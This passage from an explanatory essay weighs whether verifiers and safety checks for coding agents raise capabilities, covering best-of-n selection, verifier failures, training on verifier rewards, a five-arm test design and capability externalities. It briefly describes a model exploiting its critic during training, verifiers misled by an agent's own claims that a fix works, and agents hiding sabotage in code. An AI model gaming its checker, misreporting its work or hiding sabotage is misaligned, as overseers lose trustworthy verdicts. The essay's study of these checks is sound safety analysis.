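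Agents also change their code in response to bad advice, so counting the changes that follow a critic's comments does not show whether the critic found real faults. An untrained 4-billion-parameter critic lowered the score of GPT-OSS-120B from 20.4% to 16.8%, and the share of its patches that touched a correct file from 57.4% to 46.6%. The drop in score could be partly chance, but the drop in correct files is too large to be explained by chance.

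### Choosing among finished attempts

A verifier can raise the score without writing any code, through best-of-n selection. The idea comes from work on math word problems, for which Cobbe and colleagues (2021) trained verifiers. On software tasks, the system usually submits whichever of several candidate patches the verifier scores highest.

Wang (2025), in *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model*, reported an early result for OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. In the same month, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, combined a verifier that writes and runs tests with one that only reads the record of the attempt. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a reading verifier on a much larger scale. Anthropic used selection for one of its published scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5, as R&D World explains. All of these results are on SWE-bench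 Verified:

| Source | Main model or agent | Attempts | One attempt | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | OpenHands | 5 | 60.6% | 66.4% |
| Jain and colleagues | R2E-Gym-32B | 26 | 34.4% | 51.0% |
| R&D World | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Several | 77.2% | 82% |
| Shum and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 32 | 51.6% | 62.0% |
| Shum and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-Max | 32 | 67.0% | 74.6% |

The smallest gain in the table is 4.8 points, well outside any equivalence margin a developer could defend. The verifier may not account for all of the gain. Anthropic, for example, first discarded patches that broke existing tests, then used its scoring model to choose among the rest.

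More recently, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, trained a critic for OpenHands on records of real work. On the 148 tasks that some of eight attempts solved and others didn't, the critic chose a successful attempt 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random choice. The choice can't affect the result on the other tasks, so the gain of 15.9 points is about 4.7 points over all 500.

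These gains fit the retry formula, under which a checker helps if it accepts correct attempts more often than wrong ones. *SWE-Critix* (2026) tested a trained verifier on 43,445 attempts by coding agents. The published counts suggest that the verifier accepted 85% of the successful attempts and 36% of the failed ones.

Selection can also happen inside a single attempt. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) describes a small model that scores the agent's next action and, if necessary, has the agent propose alternatives and picks the best one. A safety checker for commands would become the same kind of selector if it scored several proposed commands and the software ran the one with the highest score.

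### Where selection fails or stops helping

A verifier can do worse than random selection. When Wang and colleagues trained a critic only on benchmark tasks, its choices among eight attempts succeeded 45.6% of the time, 12.3 points below a random choice. The same critic improved results by 12.9 points when the system took the first attempt that scored above 0.5, so its highest scores may have been the least reliable.

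Shum and colleagues found that several older verifiers didn't help Qwen3-Coder-Max. When three of these verifiers each chose from 32 attempts, the results were between 65.0% and 66.2%, slightly below the 67.0% for a single attempt. Sometimes a verifier doesn't help because its token limit is too short for the attempts. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, a version of SWE-RM could score only 0.5% of the attempts, and its choices reached 66.8%, about the same as a single attempt. With a limit of 256,000 tokens, it could score all of them and reached 74.4%.

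In experiments by Jain and colleagues, each of the two kinds of verifier levelled off at around 43% when used alone. Many of the generated tests gave correct and incorrect patches the same result, and a few passed an incorrect patch while failing a correct one. The reading verifier relied heavily on the agent's own remarks, such as a claim that the fix works. Without the record of the agent's work, its score dropped from 42.8% to 37.6%. A verifier that reads the agent's prose may select better patches but be easier to deceive, which is why Anthropic's action checker isn't given that prose.

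Generating more programs doesn't solve the problem, because the tests can fail to identify a correct one. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) drew up to 500 programs per task from a 7-billion-weight model and chose among them using tests written by a model. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, at least one program was correct for about 80% of tasks, but the selection rule found a correct one for only 54.7%. No rule using those test results could have exceeded 61.7%. More tests may not help either, if they all contain the same mistake. *Verification Trap* (2026) studied requests that contain a false statement. The error carried over into the verifier's tests, and raising their number from 5 to 30 reduced wrong choices by about three points at most.

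A developer can't use such failures as evidence of no gain. Each failure involves one verifier, one main model and one set of tasks, and the next version of any of these may change the result.

### Verifiers as training rewards

OpenAI keeps the verifier that rewards Codex during training apart from the reviewer it ships. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the two have opposite priorities. A training check should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if it raises false alarms, and it can use information about the task that no real reviewer would have. A shipped reviewer has to work out what the developer meant and keep their trust.

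If the same verifier were used both to train the model and to review its code, the model might learn to write code that gets the verifier's approval, for instance by being overcautious or stylized. That approval would then be weaker evidence of the code's quality.

Sharing the verifier would also mean that the main model could no longer be called unchanged, because training on the verifier's verdicts alters the model's weights. Comparing scores with the verifier on and off wouldn't show whether training had made the model better or worse, because both conditions would use the trained model. Measuring that effect requires a comparison with a model trained without the verdicts. Even with separate verifiers, the main model in Codex couldn't be called unchanged, because OpenAI trained the reviewing skill into the same model that writes the code.

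Such a reward can raise or lower a model's performance. Shum and colleagues trained a coding model with reinforcement learning. When rewards came from test results alone, the model solved 51.8% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt. Adding SWE-RM's scores to the reward raised this to 54.8%. When they instead used a verifier whose scores were a poor guide to the chance of success, the model scored only 15% on Terminal-Bench, half of what it scored with test results alone.

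A developer can't predict from how well a verifier selects whether training with it will succeed. Two early versions of SWE-RM improved selection by 4.7 and 4.5 points, but training with one went smoothly and training with the other collapsed. A model that trains for long against a fixed checker may also learn its weaknesses. In *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026), a model trained on an arithmetic puzzle began to exploit its critic within a few hundred updates, unless the researchers kept retraining the critic on the model's latest work.

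Even using verdicts only to choose training examples changes the model's weights. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the examples their critic rated highest, and its score rose from 46.6% to 47.8%. That is six more tasks out of 500, which could easily be chance, but the checksum of the weights would no longer match, so any claim based on that match would lose its support.

### A test with five arms

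A system may score higher with a verifier because the verdicts are accurate, or because the extra attempts help by themselves. Comparing scores with and without the verifier doesn't separate these two causes. Testers can separate them by running the same main model on the same tasks in five *arms*, or conditions.

The table gives invented results for two checkers on 1,000 permitted tasks. The broad verifier checks whether programs are correct. It accepts 95% of correct programs and 60% of wrong ones, and the agent can retry once after a block. The narrow rule blocks programs that contain a password in plain text. It wrongly blocks 1% of permitted programs, whether or not they work, and a block ends the task.

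| Arm | What the software does | Broad verifier: tasks solved | Narrow rule: tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | Delivers the first attempt | 500 | 500 |
| Logged | Runs the checker and ignores the verdict | 500 | 500 |
| Used | Acts on the verdict | 582 | 495 |
| Random | Blocks the same share of attempts at random | 475 | 495 |
| Extra attempts | Gives the agent the same number of additional attempts, with no verdict | 515 | 500 |

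In the last arm, the agent looks at its two programs and decides which to submit. The narrow rule allows no retries, so under that rule this arm is identical to having no check.

| Comparison | Broad verifier | Narrow rule | What a difference shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged minus no check | 0 | 0 | An effect of delay or of a fault in the software |
| Random minus no check | −25 | −5 | The effect of blocking and retrying as such |
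| Used minus random | +107 | 0 | The verdict contains information about correctness |
| Extra attempts minus no check | +15 | 0 | The value of more computation |
| Used minus extra attempts | +67 | −5 | What the check adds beyond that computation |
| Used minus no check | +82 | −5 | The total effect on users |

The broad verifier gains 82 tasks in total, because the information in its verdicts adds 107 and blocking itself loses 25. The narrow rule does exactly as well as random blocking on these tasks, as a safety check should if its verdicts carry no information about correctness.

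A claim of no gain is based on the last row, but if the "used minus random" row is positive, the claim may not hold once more retries are allowed. For example, the slightly informative checker from the earlier table of retries accepts 60% of correct attempts and 50% of wrong ones. With this checker and one retry, the system solves 435 tasks, fewer than the 500 it solves with no check. Random blocking at the same rate would leave only 399, so the verdicts are informative, and a developer who allows enough retries will turn the loss into a gain.

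Testers have to decide how to distribute the random blocks across tasks. If they match only the verifier's overall block rate, the comparison credits the verifier both for recognizing difficult tasks and for telling good attempts from bad ones. If they match the rate for each task, it credits only the second ability. The extra attempts should go to randomly chosen tasks, because giving them to the tasks the verifier flagged would use its verdicts. If the verifier also returns a reason, testers need another arm in which it returns only the verdict.

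All arms can start from the same first attempts, which removes much of the luck from the comparison. Gandhi and colleagues did something similar: each run with a critic shared its opening steps with the run without one. If a check only blocks, one set of logged runs is enough to score the "no check", "used" and "random" arms, because they differ only in what the software delivers. The loss is the number of correct programs that the check blocked. Measuring delay still requires a separate run with the checker switched off.

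The same arms should also run on tasks that lead to harmful code. The broad verifier blocks 22.5% of permitted work, and random blocking at that rate would also stop 22.5% of harmful programs. A safety check that stops barely more harmful programs than that gives users almost no protection while blocking their permitted work.

### Designs that support a claim of no gain

The best-supported design has a narrow safety rule, blocks without a retry and gives the agent no reason. Without a retry, a blocked task can't become a solved one. The rule should be narrow because a broad verifier, even one that only blocks, makes the delivered code more reliable. A company might then let an agent run unattended when it otherwise wouldn't, which many people would call a gain in capability.

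Each restriction has a price in safety:

| Restriction | How it prevents a gain | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow rule | The verdict contains little information about whether the program works | Vulnerabilities outside the rule, including sabotage disguised as an ordinary bug |
| Block only | The agent can't replace a rejected program | Safe solutions that the agent would have found on a second attempt |
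| No reason returned | The agent gets no hints | Repair of the flaw, which the agent may repeat in its next task |
| No choice among attempts | The checker can't pick the best program | The option of delivering the safest of several programs |
| No training on verdicts | The weights stay the same | A model that learns to write safer code in the first place |

If a checker blocks an agent without letting it retry, the agent may fail many tasks that it could have finished safely. When Wu and colleagues tested their checker Caper on dangerous tasks, safe completion rose from 17.6% to 60.8%, because the agent often found a safe way to finish after a denial. Withholding the reason for a block from the agent matters less if a person can read it in a log. But if that person tells the agent the reason or runs the blocked task again, the agent gets a retry anyway, and the claim that the check leaves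 capabilities unchanged holds only for the software, not for the way people use it.

These restrictions would remove most of what makes a reviewer like OpenAI's useful for safety, which is its judgement about the whole repository and its written explanation of what is wrong. For such a verifier, it would be more honest to drop the claim that capabilities don't improve, measure the gain and publish it.

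## Whether a check speeds up AI development in general

A verifier that raises a coding agent's score improves one product. If other developers copy the verifier or train their next models on its verdicts, the effect spreads beyond that product, and an on/off comparison can't detect this wider effect. Showing that a check does not speed up AI development in general therefore requires evidence about the whole field, which is much harder to get than a benchmark score.

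### Safety work with side effects

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed *differential technological development*, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. People can seldom stop a technology for good, but they can influence which technologies arrive first. In nanotechnology, for instance, he argued that defences should be in place before many independent powers have the means to attack.

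*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) applied this idea to AI research. It notes that general capabilities, such as reasoning and accuracy on typical tasks, can help or harm safety. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, but it can also do more damage in the wrong hands. If a researcher raises a model's score on a safety test and its general capabilities also rise, the rise in capabilities is a *capabilities externality*, and the overall effect on risk is unclear. Truthfulness is one of the paper's examples, because a model can become more truthful by being more honest about what it knows or by knowing more.

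Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to improve the balance between safety and capabilities, and advise the more cautious ones to leave capabilities roughly unchanged. A checker that does not change the main model's weights meets the stricter standard for that model. Any wider effect on capabilities has to come from what people do with the checker or what it allows them to do.

### Fifteen questions for researchers

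Hendrycks and Mazeika also wrote the *x-risk sheet*, a questionnaire for researchers about their own papers. (An x-risk, or existential risk, is one that could permanently curtail humanity's potential.) The first four questions cover the work's benefits: how it reduces risk, which hazards it addresses directly, which contributing factors it affects indirectly, and in what future scenario it could prevent a sudden, large loss of life.

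These questions are easy to answer for a narrow misuse classifier, such as one that blocks help with chemical weapons. It keeps the main model's knowledge from people who would use it to make weapons, and it adds a layer of defence when refusal training fails. For example, it would stop a poisoner from getting working instructions. A general code verifier catches flaws before the code runs, including any that an untrustworthy agent has hidden, and it reduces the work of inspecting code. It might, for example, catch a backdoor in the software that controls a power grid.

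The table gives possible answers to the next ten questions, in shortened form. The fifteenth leaves space for other remarks.

| Question | Narrow misuse classifier | General code verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 5. Are the results fragile or untested on leading models? | No, companies use such classifiers on their newest models | It varies; some verifiers help one main model and not another |
| 6. Is it implausible that a system could far outperform people at this? | No | No |
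| 7. Does it depend on expert supervision or human reliability? | Partly, because people write the rules | Partly, if an author has to act on the comments |
| 8. Does it trade off strongly against capability or economic value? | Yes, if it blocks much legitimate work | No, it saves developers time |
| 9. How does it improve safety more than capabilities? | It blocks weapons help and does little else | Hard to say, since most of the faults it finds are ordinary bugs |
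| 10. How could it hasten capabilities or risks? | A company could release a stronger model sooner | Developers could use it to select programs or train models |
| 11. Does it advance tasks that capabilities researchers usually work on? | No | Yes, writing correct programs |
| 12. Does it serve general goals, such as classification, reasoning or self-improvement? | Barely; it classifies, but only in one subject | Yes |
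| 13. Does general cognitive ability strongly predict the skill in people? | Perhaps, when chemistry requests are disguised | Probably |
| 14. Does safety improve along with, or because of, other capabilities? | Partly, since a better language model makes a better classifier | Yes |

The verifier does badly on most of the last six questions, but it does better than the classifier on question 8. Hendrycks and Mazeika included that question because competition puts pressure on companies to drop safety measures that cost them money. Companies will adopt a verifier because it makes their products better, but that improvement is also why it has a large externality. Hendrycks and Mazeika caution that no single answer decides whether a piece of work reduces existential risk.

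Their example sheets show how much the answers depend on the researcher's judgement. One covers their own paper on agents that behave morally in text adventure games. To run the experiments, they had made a language model generate text more efficiently, and they acknowledge that this contributes to capabilities research. Question 12 lists efficiency among its general goals, but they left the box unticked because other tools already offered similar speedups. They also left it unticked for their work on anomaly detection, the closest of their examples to a misuse classifier, because little of that work had led to more efficient ways of training models. Both answers are reasonable, but they didn't estimate the size of the effect in either case.

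They recommend measuring a method's effect on standard capability tests as well as on its safety goal. For a checker that only blocks, these tests would show no gain in capability, even if the checker had led to a release months earlier.

### A rule for research grants

The US National Science Foundation applied a similar idea to funding. Its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, a call for proposals with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024, excluded work that would increase safety mainly as a by-product of improving standard performance, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks.

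The rule concerns where a project's safety gain comes from, so it is narrower than a ban on research that might also improve capabilities. The misuse classifier would be eligible, but a proposal to make coding agents safer by having them fix more bugs would not. A verifier designed to find deliberately hidden sabotage could well be eligible, even if other developers later used it to train better coding agents. NSF's announcement of $10.9 million in grants for safe AI lists a Harvard project on checks and fail-safes for systems like ChatGPT. Reviewers could use the rule to judge such a proposal, but it did not require anyone to find out later how people had used the results.

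### When safety scores follow capability

A safety benchmark is a poor measure of safety progress if any stronger model scores higher on it. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how common this is. The title is the paper's term for presenting capability gains as safety progress.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores in a table $B$, with one row per model and one column per benchmark, and rescaled each column to have mean 0 and variance 1. They then found the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most, the *first principal component* $PC_1$. The capabilities score of model $i$ is

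$$(B\cdot PC_1)_i$$

The capabilities score accounts for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results. Finally, the researchers ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking agrees with the capabilities ranking (the *Spearman correlation*). Every safety benchmark is scored so that higher means safer.

| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capabilities |
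|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Withstanding attempts to trick the model | −31.4% |
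| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the average correlation between capability benchmarks is 67.5%. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks are closely tied to general capabilities and training compute. The models in the sample date from 2024 or earlier, and Llama-3 70B was among the strongest, so the values may be different today. Ren and colleagues advise repeating the analysis as training methods change.

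The low figure for jailbreaks supports the case for the misuse classifier, because it means that stronger models aren't automatically more resistant to jailbreaks. The study has no benchmark for code review. The closest are QuALITY and GPQA (77.7%), which researchers use to study how people could supervise models on work they can't judge themselves.

None of these correlations measures what happens when a developer adds a check to one model. If each model is a point on a chart with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, the correlation describes how closely the points follow a rising or falling line. A checker that only blocks harmful requests moves one point straight up, whichever way the line slopes.

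Ren and colleagues give an example of this with the Brier score, a measure of how well a model's stated confidence matches its results. Across chat models it has a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. The reason is that the score has two parts. For a model that is right with probability $p$ and always states confidence $c$, it is

$$(p-c)^2+p(1-p)$$

where lower is better. A model that is right 80% of the time and always claims to be 95% sure scores 0.1825. If its developer corrects the stated confidence to 80%, the score improves to 0.16, and the model answers exactly as many questions correctly as before. The correlation is high because accuracy varies between models, but within one model the two can change separately.

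Work on a safety benchmark may speed up AI development even if scores on it correlate only weakly with general capabilities. For example, a classifier that improves jailbreak resistance may bring forward the release of a powerful model. Ren and colleagues mention the norm of holding the model constant when comparing safety methods, which is what happens when the same model is tested with the check on and off. They don't expect such norms to last once a metric becomes popular, since improving the model is often the easiest way to improve the score.

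### Reuse, longer runs and earlier releases

A check can speed up AI development without changing the weights of the model it guards, because others may use its methods in training. The best-known precedent is learning from human feedback, which researchers concerned about safety helped to develop. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they would prefer, and the developer uses this checker's scores as a reward to train the main model. Hendrycks and Mazeika count such work among safety goals with predictable side effects on capabilities, because users prefer smarter models.

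People disagree about how much this precedent sped up the field, and no experiment can settle the question. Some safety researchers say it made ChatGPT possible much earlier and brought billions of dollars into AI. Others say the excitement came from OpenAI's decision to offer ChatGPT free to the public, since Anthropic had trained a similar assistant and used it for research without attracting much attention.

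A code verifier could also speed up AI development in general, since developers have already used verifiers to pick better programs and train stronger models. The risk is much smaller for a chemical-weapons classifier because its verdicts are of little use for training a model to program better, although the method of writing rules and generating examples from them would work for other subjects.

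A check can also make people willing to leave an agent working alone for longer. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, has gone along with longer runs and more pull requests, though nobody has shown that it caused the rise. If the users are AI researchers, some of the extra output is AI research. Suppose that programming takes up 30% of a research project and that a checker makes it 25% faster. The project then takes

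$$0.7+\frac{0.3}{1.25}=0.94$$

of its previous time. This is an upper estimate if the project also has to wait for computing power. It also assumes that the researchers would otherwise have approved commands by hand, and not run their agents unchecked.

The clearest evidence is about release dates, because a company has described the effect. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that waiting for finer safeguards, instead of launching Fable 5 with its very broad biology classifier, would have delayed general access "by weeks or months". The retuned classifier came about two months after the launch, which roughly matches that estimate.

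The earlier release benefited users, as Anthropic says. Its statement also implies that the check, which changed no weights, let the company release a more capable model to the public sooner. The statement doesn't show how much this sped up AI development. Anthropic and its vetted partners could use the same weights before the public release, so the earlier date mainly helped everyone else. The company also can't know exactly when it would have launched without the broad classifier, or whether it would have found another way to launch in June.

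A check that works can still increase risk if it leads a company to release a model earlier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company will release a model if the chance of a catastrophe is below 2%, while the public would accept only 0.1%. Without a check the chance is 3%, so the company waits. A classifier reduces it to 1%, so the company releases the model, and the public faces a 1% risk it would otherwise not have faced. If the company would have released the model anyway, the same classifier has reduced the public's risk from 3% to 1%.

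Checks can also slow AI development. Fable 5 launched with a safeguard against helping other developers build frontier language models, and Anthropic soon replaced it with a classifier. If such a classifier works, the whole set of checks could speed up or slow down the field overall.

### How heavily to weigh the side effects

Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to give externalities heavy weight when choosing what to work on. They argue mainly that capabilities already have plenty of people working on them, while many neglected safety problems can be studied without advancing capabilities. Safety researchers who need stronger models can, in their view, wait for others to build them. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, goes further. It argues that speeding up public progress towards human-level AI is obviously bad for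 anyone who sees more than a 10% chance of catastrophe, and that exceptions need much stronger evidence than people usually demand. It also rejects the excuse that others would soon have done the same work. However, the essay addresses people who advance capabilities on purpose, not those whose misuse classifier does so as a side effect.

Critics within the AI safety community accept that the side effects exist but think they are usually small, and that researchers should estimate them instead of avoiding whole topics. They compare the harm from speeding up AI with the benefit of the safety work like this:

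$$\frac{\text{harm}}{\text{benefit}}=A\times B\times C$$

Here $A$ is safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers, $B$ is how much a safety researcher speeds up capabilities compared with someone working on them directly, and $C$ is the harm from a month of faster capabilities divided by the benefit from a month of faster safety research. With guesses of 1% to 10% for $A$, 10% for $B$ and 10 for $C$, the harm is between 1% and 10% of the benefit. That is worth considering when choosing between two similar projects, but is hardly a reason to give up a good one. The critics add that avoiding 30% of safety topics would lose more than 30% of the benefit, because researchers would crowd into the topics that remain.

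The result depends almost entirely on $B$, which is also the value people disagree about most. If safety researchers speed up capabilities as much as other researchers do, $B$ is 1 and the harm rises to between 10% and 100% of the benefit. Some people believe that the best safety ideas advance capabilities ten times as much as ordinary research does. If they're right, the harm is at least as large as the benefit. $B$ also varies between projects. For the misuse classifier, it's probably close to zero if we ignore the classifier's effect on release dates. It could be close to 1 for the code verifier, because many capabilities researchers want better programs.

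The critics also object to judging research by the ratio of safety to capabilities. A project that produces one unit of safety progress and no capability gain has an infinite ratio, but a project that produces ten units of safety progress and one unit of capability gain may well be better. If one unit of capability gain does as much harm as $X$ units of safety progress do good, the first project is worth 1 and the second is worth $10-X$, so the second is better whenever $X$ is less than 9.

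A more basic objection is that safety and capability often can't be separated. Companies hesitate to use systems that fail unpredictably or state falsehoods with confidence, so work on robustness and honesty makes AI more useful and valuable. The objection is certainly right if capability means how well an AI system does what people want, because that is also a large part of being safe. Hendrycks and Mazeika use a narrower meaning, close to general problem-solving ability, and in that sense safety can improve without capability improving. For example, *adversarial training* makes image classifiers harder to fool but lowers their accuracy on ordinary images. The *Safetywashing* figures support both sides, since scores on about half of the safety benchmarks closely follow capability and the rest don't. The textbook chapter *Safety and General Capabilities* adds that a model with better reasoning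 may give fewer harmful answers but also deceive people more skilfully.

The arguments on all sides include few measurements of whether a check speeds up AI development in general. Ren and colleagues measured benchmarks, not the influence of research on the field. Anthropic's "weeks or months" is one company's account of a decision it didn't take, and the values of $A$, $B$ and $C$ are guesses.

Developers could collect better evidence with little effort. Before building a classifier, a company could record the release dates it expects for the model with and without the classifier, and publish both later. It could log how much of its own AI research its agents do in sessions that it would not have allowed without a checker. Anyone who publishes a verifier or its training data could keep track of who uses either to train models. These records would replace some of the guesses about a particular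 check, though they would not give a precise figure for the whole field.
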